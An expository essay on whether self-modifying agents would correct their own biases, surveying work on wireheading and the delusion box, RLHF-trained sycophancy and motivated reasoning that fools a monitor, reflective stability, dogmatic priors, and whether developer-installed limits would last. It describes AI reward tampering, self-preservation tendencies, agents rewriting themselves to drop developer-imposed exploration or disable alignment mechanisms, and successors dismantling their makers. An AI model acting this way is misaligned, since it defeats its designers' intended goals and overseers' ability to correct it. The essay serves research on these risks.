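A bias can also help by offsetting another flaw in the same agent. In 2002, the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed an explanation of this kind for human overconfidence. Suppose a task takes effort worth 10 now and may bring a reward of 30 later. It is worth doing if the chance of success is above about 33%. Someone who is too impatient and gives later rewards half their proper weight will attempt it only if they think the chance is above about 67%. If they also overestimate every chance by 20 percentage points, they will attempt it whenever the true chance is above about 47%. They still miss some good opportunities, but fewer than they would without the overconfidence.

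Correcting only the overconfidence would make this person less successful, while correcting only the impatience would leave them attempting tasks that aren't worth the effort, with a true chance of success as low as 0.14. They do best by correcting both. The example applies to software only if the software has a flaw that overconfidence offsets. An AI agent that tends to abandon long tasks too early might benefit from expecting to succeed. But its developers, or the agent itself if it can self-modify, could change how it weighs later rewards, and it would then no longer need the overconfidence. This benefit therefore gives an agent a reason to correct the two flaws together or in the right order, and only a temporary reason to keep either.

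### When the goal is tied to a signal

An agent may also prefer distorted information because its goal depends on what it observes. Suppose a cleaning robot has a faulty camera that misses some dirt. The fault makes the robot less successful if its goal is a clean floor, but more successful if its goal is for the camera to report no dirt. With the second goal, the robot would do even better by covering the lens.

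In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau studied this possibility using an imaginary "delusion box" between the agent and the world, which the agent can program to change its own observations. They considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. The first, a reinforcement-learning agent, tries to maximise a reward that arrives as part of its observations, so it can set the box to deliver the highest possible reward, 1, at every step.

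This agent does not need to be certain that the box exists. Suppose it gives the box a probability P and would earn an average reward of r by ignoring the box if it exists. Trying to use the box is worth at least P. Ignoring it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will use the box once P is above 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds if r is 0.5.

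The second agent pursues a goal defined by its observations, so it can make the box display success if that is quicker than achieving the goal. The third tries to predict what it will observe next, so it can make the box produce something perfectly predictable. Only the fourth, which seeks to learn as much as possible about its environment, avoids constant use of the box, because it can learn little about the outside world from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau give arguments for these claims rather than full proofs.

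The reinforcement-learning agent only needs to use the box to distort its reward, and can leave the rest of its observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau argue that if the world can also alter the agent's code, then under reasonable conditions this agent's best policy is the same as that of an agent that only wants to survive, since it must stay intact to keep collecting its reward. It would then have good reason to correct a false belief about threats to its hardware while leaving the distorted reward alone. But the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see of the world, so they face a conflict between using the box and watching for danger.

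In these cases the distortion serves the agent's actual goal but defeats the one its designers intended. Miller and colleagues similarly say that if an agent abandons a task to manipulate the internal counter that measures its progress, the designers were wrong about its goal. Its goal was always a high number on the counter, and the task was only a means to it.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes a different definition of the goal, in which the agent learns a model of the world from its observations and actions, then calculates utility from the state of the world in that model. Hibbard compares this with caring about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Because he wants them to be well, he has reason to avoid anything that would mislead him about them. Watching a film changes what he sees without changing what he believes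 about the dogs. Similarly, an agent that knows the delusion box is producing a picture of a clean floor has no reason to think the floor is clean.

Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples but gives no general proof that such agents won't delude themselves. The designers must describe what the agent should care about before it has learned its model, and the description may not match anything the agent learns. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* adds that the model must be accurate, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This requirement gives the agent a reason to correct errors in its model, whereas an agent that wants only a high reward signal has no reason to correct errors in the signal itself.

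### Biases that training rewards

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People, or another model used in their place, compare pairs of answers. A reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that get high scores from the reward model. If the preferred answers share a bias, training can strengthen it.

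Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is a familiar example. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, mention it among the tendencies that developers can accidentally train into a model when reward signals are imperfect. Suppose 30% of users who ask a model to check their work have made a mistake, and users approve of 90% of answers that agree with them and 50% of answers that correct them. A model that always agrees gets 90% approval, while a model that is always right gets 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78%. Sycophancy increases approval, which is the training signal here, and perhaps improves the user's mood, but it doesn't help the user get correct work.

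Howe and Carroll tested whether training that rewards one kind of answer also distorts the reasoning that leads to it. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model, to write out its reasoning before answering. In one setting, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. In each of four others, they rewarded it for consistently recommending one kind of option: safe options, risky options, immediate payoffs or delayed payoffs. Each training set contained 230 to 238 examples. In each of ten rounds, the model produced 16 answers to every example, and the researchers trained it towards the best-scoring answer and away from the worst.

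They then gave each model a written "constitution" of principles that conflicted with its training. For instance, a model trained to recommend immediate payoffs had to follow principles that favoured long-term benefit. The models followed these principles less and less as training progressed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated their reasoning on a scale from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated, meaning that the model reasoned towards a conclusion it had already reached). The ratings rose steadily in all five settings. One model justified taking a smaller immediate payoff partly by suggesting that it might not need the larger one in a year.

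Howe and Carroll trained one model to recommend safe options and another to recommend risky ones. Each found reasons for the option it had learned to recommend, so a fixed preference for risk or caution in the original model can't explain both results. The reward depended on the models' answers and their format. The models saw a constitution only after training, so they weren't rewarded for arguing around it, and their motivated reasoning was a side effect.

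These results call for caution because Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one small model, with only about 60 examples per setting. In most settings, they asked the model to say what it thought the right answer was before it worked through the principles, which makes rationalisation more likely. When they simply told it to follow the principles, it complied more often, but in most settings its compliance still fell during training. To check Gemini's ratings, one author scored 50 examples from a single setting and came within a point of Gemini on 46. The reasoning increasingly fooled a smaller model that monitored it.

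If the model's goal is whatever training rewarded, its distorted reasoning at least fits that goal, and it has no clear reason to correct it. But the reasoning is an error if the model's goal is to follow the constitution. The experiment can't show which goal the model has, and such a small model may not have a stable goal of either kind.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, showed how training can strengthen a bias that nobody wants. They first trained a model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer requests containing the words "can you" in two ways. About half of its answers were meant to be good and mention "AI", often for no reason, while the rest were meant to be poor and not mention it. They then collected four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them by helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best answer with the worst.

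Only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. When people compared the answers, the imbalance was similar, at 36.05% to 1.31%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself. When the researchers gave it pairs of answers with similar content, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the preference data recorded which answer was preferred and not why, so the reward model learned to give higher scores for the word as well as for quality. Given pairs with similar content, it scored the answer that mentioned "AI" higher 76.9% of the time.

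Before this training, 19.4% of the model's answers to test prompts contained the word "AI". After training with either of two standard methods, almost all of them did. Hahm and colleagues also tried a method that leaves the model unchanged, generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The share containing "AI" rose from 20% with one answer to 60% with sixteen. The same method amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of particular brands, and a tendency towards self-preservation. When the bias was less strongly linked to quality, the share of biased answers still rose from 11.0% to 33.2%, but it did not rise when biased and unbiased answers were about equally good.

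Existing remedies that limited the bias also limited improvements in quality. Two reward models designed to resist such problems kept the share of biased answers to at most 59% and 67%, but the trained model's answers then beat the original model's only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third, the share of biased answers reached almost 100%, and the trained model won more than 90% of comparisons. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons had suppressed most of the increase in bias by the fifth round, but quality improved more slowly.

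"Alignment tampering" doesn't require the model to know that it is in training, although the name suggests a scheme. The mentions of "AI" serve neither the people who compare the answers nor any evident goal of the model. If someone had planted a preference for a brand in the same way, the bias would serve that person. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between bias and quality into their model, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. However, they found that a preference data set with this link could strengthen the bias in models without the link. The share of biased answers rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one such model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another.

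A further experiment distinguishes a bias that raises reward from one that only occurs alongside something else that does. Hahm and colleagues replaced their reward model with four independent ones, all of which gave higher scores to answers without "AI" when the content was similar. Picking the highest-scoring answer still increased the bias, because most of the good answers available contained the word. An agent seeking a high score from one of these four models would have reason to write equally good answers without the word, whereas under the original reward model it would have reason to keep it.

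## Checking whether the agent could recognise the bias

An agent judges its own reasoning with the beliefs and methods it already has, so even a very damaging bias may look like sound judgement to it. Suppose the optimistic gambler, which overstates its chances by 0.15, takes a series of gambles that each have a 0.4 chance of success. It predicts that 55% will succeed. No single failure looks suspicious, because gambles with a 55% chance often fail, so the gambler can notice the fault only by checking its record. Suppose 40 of the first 100 gambles succeed. If the prediction were right, the success rate would typically differ from 55% by about one standard error, which is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.05. The actual rate is about three standard errors too low, which would happen by luck in only about 2 of every 1,000 such records.

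A short record is much weaker evidence of bias. After four successes in ten gambles, the success rate is less than one standard error below the prediction. Smaller biases also take longer to detect. If the gambler overstated its chances by only 0.05, it would need about 900 gambles, instead of 100, to expect a gap of three standard errors.

The gambler's conclusion also depends on how likely it thought bias was beforehand. Forty successes in 100 are about 92 times as likely if the true chance is 40% as if it is 55%. If those are the only possibilities the gambler considers, and it gave the lower figure a 1% chance at the start, it should now give it about 48%. If it started at one in a million, it is still below one in 10,000. If it started at zero, it will stay at zero whatever the record.

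A bias leaves a record like this if it affects predictions that the agent later sees tested. Biases about options the agent turns down often leave none. Suppose an agent thinks that a certain kind of gamble succeeds 45% of the time, when the true figure is 60%, and so declines every one. If it learns only the results of gambles it takes, it will never discover the error. An agent is therefore more likely to discover undue optimism than undue pessimism, which can last indefinitely. A final goal also leaves no such record, because it implies no predictions.

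Other biases distort how an agent reads its record. Suppose the gambler also dismisses half of its 60 failures as flukes. It then counts 40 successes in 70 gambles and concludes that it succeeds 57% of the time, slightly more often than it predicted. A longer record will only make it more confident. It could avoid this by deciding in advance to count every result, but it would first have to suspect that its judgement of flukes was unreliable.

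In the discussion of *Why Reflective Stability is Important*, one commenter points out that an AI's decision theory might also lead it to conclude, wrongly, that this theory is the best one.

### Reflective stability

Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can choose how to build a successor or rewrite its own code, it will build only successors that think the same way in that respect.

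He contrasts this with reflective consistency, which requires only that the agent would approve of a successor like itself. A satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, has this weaker property. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes one that wants an expected total of nine paperclips, so it is content once it is 90% sure that it has built ten. It would approve of building another satisficer that would reach the target, but it might equally approve of building a maximiser, which tries to make as many paperclips as possible, because that would reach the target too. A paperclip maximiser, however, would normally build only other paperclip maximisers, so its goal is reflectively stable.

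*Closest stable alternative preferences* calls it "almost a theorem" that agents that maximise expected utility are stable under self-modification. The claim has many conditions, including that other agents care only about what the agent decides, not about its internal structure. The firm that benefits from a visible overestimate of demand doesn't meet this condition.

A stable agent need not have accurate beliefs or good goals. A paperclip maximiser is stable if it remains a paperclip maximiser, and an agent can maximise expected utility given false beliefs. Whether a bias is stable depends on what the agent expects to happen if it removes the bias, and the bias may affect that expectation.

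### The belief that 51 is prime

An example in the discussion of Krueger's post is an agent that is certain 51 is prime. The agent would supposedly leave this belief out of its successor, which could then discover that 51 is not prime.

This works if the agent writes its successor from scratch, gives it a general method for identifying primes, and never consults its own belief about 51. But programmers usually make a new version of a program by copying the old one and changing the parts that need improvement. The agent sees nothing wrong with its belief about 51, so it would have no reason to remove that belief from a copy. To save time, it might also give its successor a list of primes that includes 51.

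Testing the successor could also preserve the error. If the successor reports that 51 is composite, the agent has to conclude that the successor is wrong, because the agent is certain that 51 is prime. A careful agent would then modify the successor until it answered that 51 is prime. Omohundro expects self-improving agents to be careful about changing themselves, but in this case a careless agent would be more likely to lose the bias.

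The agent is also less rational than the example suggests. If it can multiply, it can work out that 3 × 17 is 51, and it can't coherently be certain of both this and that 51 is prime. Either it never connects the two beliefs, or it has to doubt something about multiplication, in which case it may make other mistakes when designing its successor.

The example therefore describes one way a bias could disappear without the agent recognising it, but not a general tendency. This is most plausible when the agent rebuilds its reasoning instead of editing it and the false belief seems easy to verify. If the agent thinks a belief is important and hard to discover, it has good reason to build that belief into a successor.

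### What a hyperbolic discounter locks in

An agent that discounts hyperbolically can foresee a conflict with its later self. Suppose it values a reward of A due in D days at A/(1 + D), and it can choose between 10 on day 10 and 15 on day 11. Today, on day 0, the 10 is worth 10/11 ≈ 0.91 and the 15 is worth 15/12 = 1.25, so the agent plans to wait for the 15. On day 9, both are worth 5. On day 10, the 10 is worth 10 and the 15 is worth 7.5, so the agent takes the 10.

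Economists call such an agent naive if it doesn't foresee this change and sophisticated if it does. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of a naive person who plays video games today, sincerely intending to clean their room tomorrow, and makes the same plan again the next day. A sophisticated person might clean half the room today, or promise a roommate $1,000 if it isn't clean tomorrow. A naive agent that kept track of what it intended to do and what it did could learn that it was wrong about its own future behaviour.

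Miller and Yampolskiy argue that preferences of this kind aren't irrational by economists' usual definition. An agent can disagree with its past self, just as two people can disagree, without either being irrational. But the agent still has an instrumental reason to prevent the later choice, because that choice is a loss by its present preferences. It would give up as much as 1.25 − 0.91 = 0.34 today to make sure it waits.

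It could do this by changing how its later self discounts rewards. In Miller and Yampolskiy's version, the new weight on a reward is 1/(1 + t + m), where t is the time until the reward arrives and m is the time since the agent made the change. On day 10, the reward of 10 has a weight of 1/(1 + 0 + 10) = 1/11, and the reward of 15 has a weight of 1/(1 + 1 + 10) = 1/12. These are the same weights the agent gives them today, so its later self waits for the 15.

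The agent has not become an exponential discounter, which would reduce a reward's value by the same proportion for each day of delay. Delaying a reward from today to tomorrow still halves its value, so the agent would take 10 now over 15 tomorrow. Delaying it from day 10 to day 11 reduces its value by about 8%, and from day 100 to day 101 by about 1%. The change preserves whatever ranking the agent has when it makes the change, so if it had waited until day 10, it would have locked in a preference for 10 that day over 15 the next.

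Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Time Consistent Discounting* that an agent's discounting is time-consistent if and only if the agent always gives the same relative weights to the same future dates, whatever those weights are. Exponential discounting is the only method that remains consistent when the agent measures every delay from the present. An observer who regards exponential discounting as the correct standard would therefore still find a bias after the agent had fixed everything it considered wrong.

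The agent may also keep its discounting and restrict its later choices instead. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could even reduce its later self's intelligence or access to information, so that the later self would find it safer to follow the original plan.

### Successors of causal decision theorists

An agent's decision rule can imply that the agent should replace that rule. Under causal decision theory, an agent compares actions by what each would cause, and treats everything the action can't affect as fixed. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, apply this theory to an agent that plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Each player cooperates or defects. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

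The two players reason identically, so they will make the same choice. But neither choice causes the other, so each player treats the chance p that its opponent will cooperate as fixed. Cooperating is then worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is worth more whatever p is, so both players defect and get 1 each.

Suppose the agent can change its code before anyone copies it. The copy will inherit the change, so if the agent makes itself cooperate, both players will cooperate and it will get 2. It therefore stops following causal decision theory. If it gets the same opportunity after the copying, it refuses, because the change would no longer affect the copy. It reaches opposite conclusions about the same change even though it wants the same outcomes both times.

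Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent would change itself to always do whatever would have been best according to the causal effects it could foresee at the time of the change. The Arbital entry *Son of CDT* explains the result using Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor offers an agent two boxes. The first visibly contains $1,000, and the second contains $1 million only if the predictor expected the agent to take that box alone. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already in them, and usually gets only $1,000. The successor it builds takes only the second box if the predictor based its prediction on the successor's code, but takes both if the predictor examined the original agent and worked out what successor it would build.

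This remaining weakness could lead to large losses. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a researcher who has the agent's original code can threaten an attack that would cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will make the threat only if the agent seems sure to pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can change itself to refuse all such demands. If it were the kind of agent that would do this, the researcher could predict that from the original code and would not make the threat. But the agent thinks its choice can't affect a prediction based on its earlier code. It therefore expects that refusing would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million, and under some assumptions it would pay $49 million to avoid the improvement.

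Whether this is a bias depends on the standard of rationality. Many decision theorists think it is rational to defect against a copy, and after the copying the agent would agree with them. Soares and Fallenstein think it is a mistake. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes an alternative theory, in which an agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a certain answer everywhere it is used, including in copies of the agent and predictions of its behaviour. It calls this theory reflectively stable "so far as we know" in fair problems, roughly those where an agent's results depend on what it would do and not on how it decides.

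The successor also depends on the situations the agent expects to face. A causal decision theorist that expected large rewards for always choosing the alphabetically first option would build a successor that did so. Its willingness to abandon its own rule is therefore not evidence that it would adopt a better one in general, because it would adopt whichever rule it expected to bring the best results, and its original rule would determine what it expected.

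### Beliefs that an agent never tests

A bad starting belief can last indefinitely even in an otherwise ideal agent. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could describe and gives each a prior weight. It updates these weights by the rules of probability and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It requires unlimited computing power, so nobody could build it.

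Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on its prior weights. For any policy that a computer could follow, however poor, they construct a "dogmatic prior". This prior gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again once the agent deviates.

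Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1 and that ε is a small positive number. The punishing environment gets a weight of 1/(1 + ε), and the usual mixture of environments gets the remaining ε/(1 + ε). If the agent departs from the policy, it expects nothing in the punishing environment and an average reward of at most 1 in the others. Departing is therefore worth no more than

1/(1 + ε) × 0 + ε/(1 + ε) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε)

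which is less than ε. The agent will follow the policy for as long as it expects an average reward above ε from doing so.

For example, suppose ε is 0.01 and the policy is to eat at the same restaurant every night, for a reward of 0.3. The restaurant next door would give a reward of 0.9. The agent is 99% sure that eating there would ruin the rest of its existence, so it values trying it at less than 0.01 and never goes.

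More experience at the usual restaurant doesn't help. The punishing environment and the usual mixture make identical predictions about every meal there, so no meal is evidence for one over the other. After 10,000 meals, the agent will be very good at predicting the meals it eats, but it will still be 99% sure. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI learns the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it doesn't take.

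Good's theorem doesn't help the agent either, because it applies only to free information, and the agent believes that getting this information would drastically reduce its utility. Although the agent reasons soundly at every step, it can still do very badly. If its task is to predict a series of ones and zeros, a dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

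Leike and Hutter identify some exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward does well at predicting digits because "no threat of hell can deter it". A far-sighted agent can also overcome a bad prior if it considers only environments where no mistake is permanent.

Developers could also make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a possible environment at random, weighted by its credences, and acts for a while as if it were the real one. The restaurant-goer would eventually pick an ordinary environment and might then try the place next door. But exploration requires an agent to do things it thinks are probably disastrous, and in a world with real traps it will sometimes be right. The dogmatic agent would see no reason to start exploring, so someone else would have to make it explore.

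Leike and Hutter designed the dogmatic prior to prove a point and regard it as unnatural, although there is no agreed account of what a natural prior would be. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result by pairing each environment with a much more heavily weighted twin that behaves identically until the agent departs from the policy.

An agent's untested belief is most likely to last if testing it seems dangerous and it has no implications for anything else the agent observes. Most untested beliefs are easier to correct. For example, an agent that thinks the food next door is bad could change its mind when it sees a queue outside. The queue would not reassure an agent that expects ruin only if it goes there itself.

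Building a successor would probably not remove such a belief. The agent that is sure about 51 expects its successor to reach the same conclusion on its own. The dogmatic agent expects that a successor without its fear would try something new and be ruined, so it has a reason to give its successor the same fear.

### Improvement without limit, and limits without end

Krueger's comparison with counting applies to all these agents. Repeatedly adding one never reaches infinity, and an agent might likewise keep improving by its own standard without ever adopting a form of reasoning that this standard rejects.

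The dogmatic agent could become a thousand times faster and still eat at the same restaurant. A causal decision theorist's successor could build a better successor of its own, but Arbital notes that all later generations would still give special treatment to the moment when the original agent first wrote the new code. Neither agent has a reason to take the one step that would remove its limitation.

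But the comparison doesn't show that a given agent faces such a limit. Adding one is the same operation every time, whereas an agent may learn something that changes which improvements it would approve, as the optimistic gambler did by counting its successes. The argument that self-modification usually ends in rational agents relies on cases like the gambler's, and Krueger's comparison fits the dogmatic agent better than the gambler.

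The limit also applies only to changes that the agent chooses. Krueger thinks that random changes, combined with something like natural selection, might take AI systems past limits that they would never cross deliberately. Developers might also take a system past such limits by retraining it. So a bias might disappear even if the agent would not remove it itself.

### Whether installed limits would last

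Developers could deliberately limit a system to make it easier to control. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes reflective stability as the problem of designing alignment mechanisms that an AI would not disable if it could. It says the resulting difficulties are not obviously present in current language models. In theory, whether a limit would last depends on whether the agent would see it as an obstacle to its present goal.

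Whether a short horizon is an obstacle depends on how developers define it. Suppose an agent cares about everything up to Friday and nothing afterwards. On Wednesday its deadline is still Friday, so it agrees with its earlier self and has no reason to change its horizon. Lattimore and Hutter show that a fixed deadline is time-consistent.

An agent whose horizon moves forward with time may not follow its own plans. In one of their examples, an agent cares only about its rewards at the current step and the next. It can collect a reward of 1/2 now, or wait and collect 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. It decides to wait for the 2/3. At the next step, it can see the 3/4 and decides to wait again. It always plans to collect the reward at the next step, so it never gets anything.

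If the agent could foresee this, it would have a reason to commit to collecting the 2/3. That would remove the moving horizon but not make the agent more far-sighted, since it would still care about nothing beyond the second step. The same is true of the agent in the discussion of Krueger's post that cares only about the next hour and builds a successor that cares only about that same fixed hour. By contrast, an agent that cares only about its present reward has no reason to change itself or build a successor if the benefits come later, so this very short horizon could be more durable than a slightly longer one.

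The agent might also change its behaviour without changing its horizon. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that treats its later selves as other players in a game. It waits at the first step because it expects its next self to collect the reward. That self does collect the reward, because it expects the one after it to wait. The agent gets 2/3, although it is as short-sighted as before. Developers who rely on a short horizon therefore can't assume the agent will keep behaving the same way as it learns more about itself.

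Whether an agent would remove restrictions on what it can believe depends more on whether it notices their effects. Suppose an agent can consider only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 50% of the time or 70% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. After 30 heads in 100 tosses, the agent is almost certain that the coin is fair, because this result is more than 100 billion times as likely under that hypothesis as under the other. But a fair coin should produce about 50 heads, and 30 is four standard errors below that.

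The agent will see that something is wrong if it checks how well its favourite hypothesis fits the data, but not if it only compares its hypotheses with each other. If predicting the coin matters to its goal, it then has a reason to look for other explanations, as the convergent rationality thesis would suggest. Whether it can find one depends on whether the restriction applies to all of its reasoning or only to the part that predicts coins.

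A restriction that never produces a failed prediction should last longer, and the dogmatic prior is an extreme example. But it would be a dangerous way to control a system, because the agent would follow its developers' policy even if that policy turned out to be bad. Nothing the agent observed while following the policy would reveal the mistake unless its expected reward fell almost to zero.

Modest targets are less secure than they seem, because a satisficer may have no reason either to keep its limit or to remove it. In the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, one commenter argued that a satisficer takes the first acceptable option it finds, so its choice depends on the order in which it considers its options. That is a good objection to the word "want", but it isn't very reassuring, because nothing in the satisficer's goal rules out building a maximiser if it considers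 that option before a more modest plan.

If a system would not correct a feature of its reasoning by itself, its developers need another way to get that feature right. A comment on Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* suggests that they could either work out the right setting and build it in from the start, or build a system that is motivated to defer to human judgement about the setting. Deference would let people correct their own mistakes later, but only if the motivation to defer was itself reflectively stable.

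## Checking whether the agent would risk changing itself

An agent that changes its own reasoning may break something more valuable than what it repairs. In the decision rule above, R stands for this risk. It equals q × D, where q is the chance that the change damages the agent's goal or its ability to pursue that goal, and D is what the agent would lose if that happened.

In the earlier example, an agent could gain 2,000 by correcting a bias at a cost of 500, for a net gain of 1,500. Suppose it would lose 100,000 if it botched the correction. If the chance of that is 1%, R is 1,000 and the correction still leaves the agent 500 better off on average. If the chance is 2%, R is 2,000 and the correction leaves it 500 worse off on average. The agent breaks even at a chance of 1.5%.

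A longer future barely raises the risk the agent should accept. If it expects to make ten times as many decisions, it gains 20,000 from the correction, but a botched change would lose it 1,000,000 because the damage also lasts ten times as long. The break-even chance of a botched change rises only to 1.95%, and it never goes above 2% however long the future is.

Testing the change on a copy first helps more. If the agent catches nine out of ten botched changes this way, a 2% risk falls to 0.2%, R falls to 200, and the correction leaves 1,300 minus whatever the testing uses up. Keeping a backup also helps, but if the change has altered the agent's goal, somebody else must decide whether to restore the old version, because the altered agent would judge by its new goal and might see nothing to undo.

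### When an agent's changes to itself are harmless

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies idealised agents that can rewrite themselves at any time. Each action determines both what the agent does in the world and which policy or utility function it will use at the next step. Whether such an agent harms itself depends on how it values the future.

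In one example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score of 1. Suppose the agent averages 0.6 per game now and would average 0.1 if it no longer cared about winning. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless series of games worth 0.6 each has a total value of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The three kinds of agent they compare would value the rewrite as follows.

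| Agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Who it expects to choose later moves | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have by then | Its present or its rewritten self | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present self | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its rewritten self | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the rewrite. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score, although it might instead become indifferent to being switched off. The ignorant agent has no preference about the rewrite because it doesn't realise that it would affect its play, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal.

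Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy for its goal, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal for that goal in the situations it actually reaches. Suppose the agent is playing a game and considers a new policy that would play badly after a certain reply from its opponent. Because the agent is realistic, it counts those bad moves when it evaluates the new policy, so it rates that policy below its current one and rejects it. Any policy it does adopt must be as good as the current one, so the same reasoning applies at the next step.

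"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that self-modification is harmless to an agent's original goal if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current goal. The original goal may itself be a bad one. The theorem also doesn't rule out such an agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins, because that changes what the agent observes and not what it wants.

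The proof assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows what every change would do, so an agent whose planning is faulty can't rely on it. The proof also doesn't imply that a realistic agent would correct a false belief. Such an agent might even remove a remedy that someone else had added. For example, developers could make the dogmatic restaurant-goer try new places, but Everitt and colleagues note that exploration usually lowers expected utility by the agent's own estimate, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring.

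### What happens when the agent plans imperfectly

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) drops the assumption of perfect planning. It defines an ε-optimiser as an agent whose choices always have an expected discounted utility within a small amount ε of the best available. It finds that even a tiny ε can lead to complete failure if the agent can modify itself.

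Suppose an agent with an ε of 0.1 can earn a reward of at most 1 per step and has a discount factor of 0.9. Its future rewards are then worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. It considers switching to a program that works perfectly for 44 steps and does nothing useful after that. From step 45 on, the agent would lose rewards worth up to 10 at that point. Discounted back to the first step, that loss is at most 0.9⁴⁴ × 10 ≈ 0.097. This is less than ε, so the agent might make the switch.

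The general result follows from the same reasoning. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ at the first step, where γ is the discount factor. The agent's first choice can't give up more than ε, so γᵗ⁻¹ × δ is at most ε. The agent also can't lose more than everything ahead of it, so the largest expected loss at step t is

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

In the example, this limit is 0.1 at the first step, about 0.29 at step 11, 0.82 at step 21 and 2.4 at step 31, and it reaches the full 10 by step 45. Heavier discounting makes the decline faster, and with a discount factor of 0.5, the agent could lose everything by the sixth step. An agent that couldn't modify itself would have to make a nearly optimal choice at every step, so its loss would never exceed 0.1.

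Other imperfections don't grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues also considered perfect planners with a slightly wrong goal, slightly wrong beliefs or too much impatience. With the same discount factor of 0.9, an agent whose goal is off by up to 0.01 at each step loses at most 0.2. One whose beliefs about what it will observe next are off by up to 0.01 loses at most about 1.65. These limits are the same at every step, whether or not the agent can modify itself, because a perfect planner rejects any change that looks worse by its current beliefs and goal.

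These are limits on the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can change itself without restriction, that nobody corrects it, and that it has no explicit knowledge of its own imperfection. Such knowledge might make the agent more reluctant to modify itself, but the agent could also reason incorrectly about its imperfection.

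An agent that plans well but has outdated information about road closures can safely update that information once it has evidence that the roads are open. An agent that is careless about distant consequences has a stronger reason to change how it plans, but it may overlook the distant consequences of that change. It would do better to have a more reliable system, or its developers, check the new planner before it switches.

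### Whether an improved agent would threaten the original

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that the danger is serious enough to stop most AI systems from improving themselves. A familiar reason to fear advanced AI is that a more capable system may have different goals from its makers, and may take their resources or disable them to achieve those goals. Salib argues that the same applies when the maker is itself an AI.

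Suppose an AI that makes paperclips builds a more capable successor. If it gives the successor a different task, such as collecting steel, the successor may dismantle the first AI's hardware for the metal. If it copies its own goal into the successor, the two may still compete. The "I" in a goal like "maximise the paperclips I make" refers to a different system in each copy, so the successor would gain by taking all the wire.

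The AI could try to avoid this by having the successor learn from exactly the same reward signal, or by retraining itself instead of building a separate system. Salib objects that a system can learn a goal that only resembles the one its training rewarded. He cites an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys. During training, there were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. Researchers then gave the agent twice as many keys as chests, and it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

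The paperclip maker might similarly have learned to value bending wire. More training could produce a successor that values casting clips from molten metal, because casting is faster. The successor would earn more reward, but the original would regard it as a failure. The original can't simply copy its learned goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters that nobody yet knows how to interpret.

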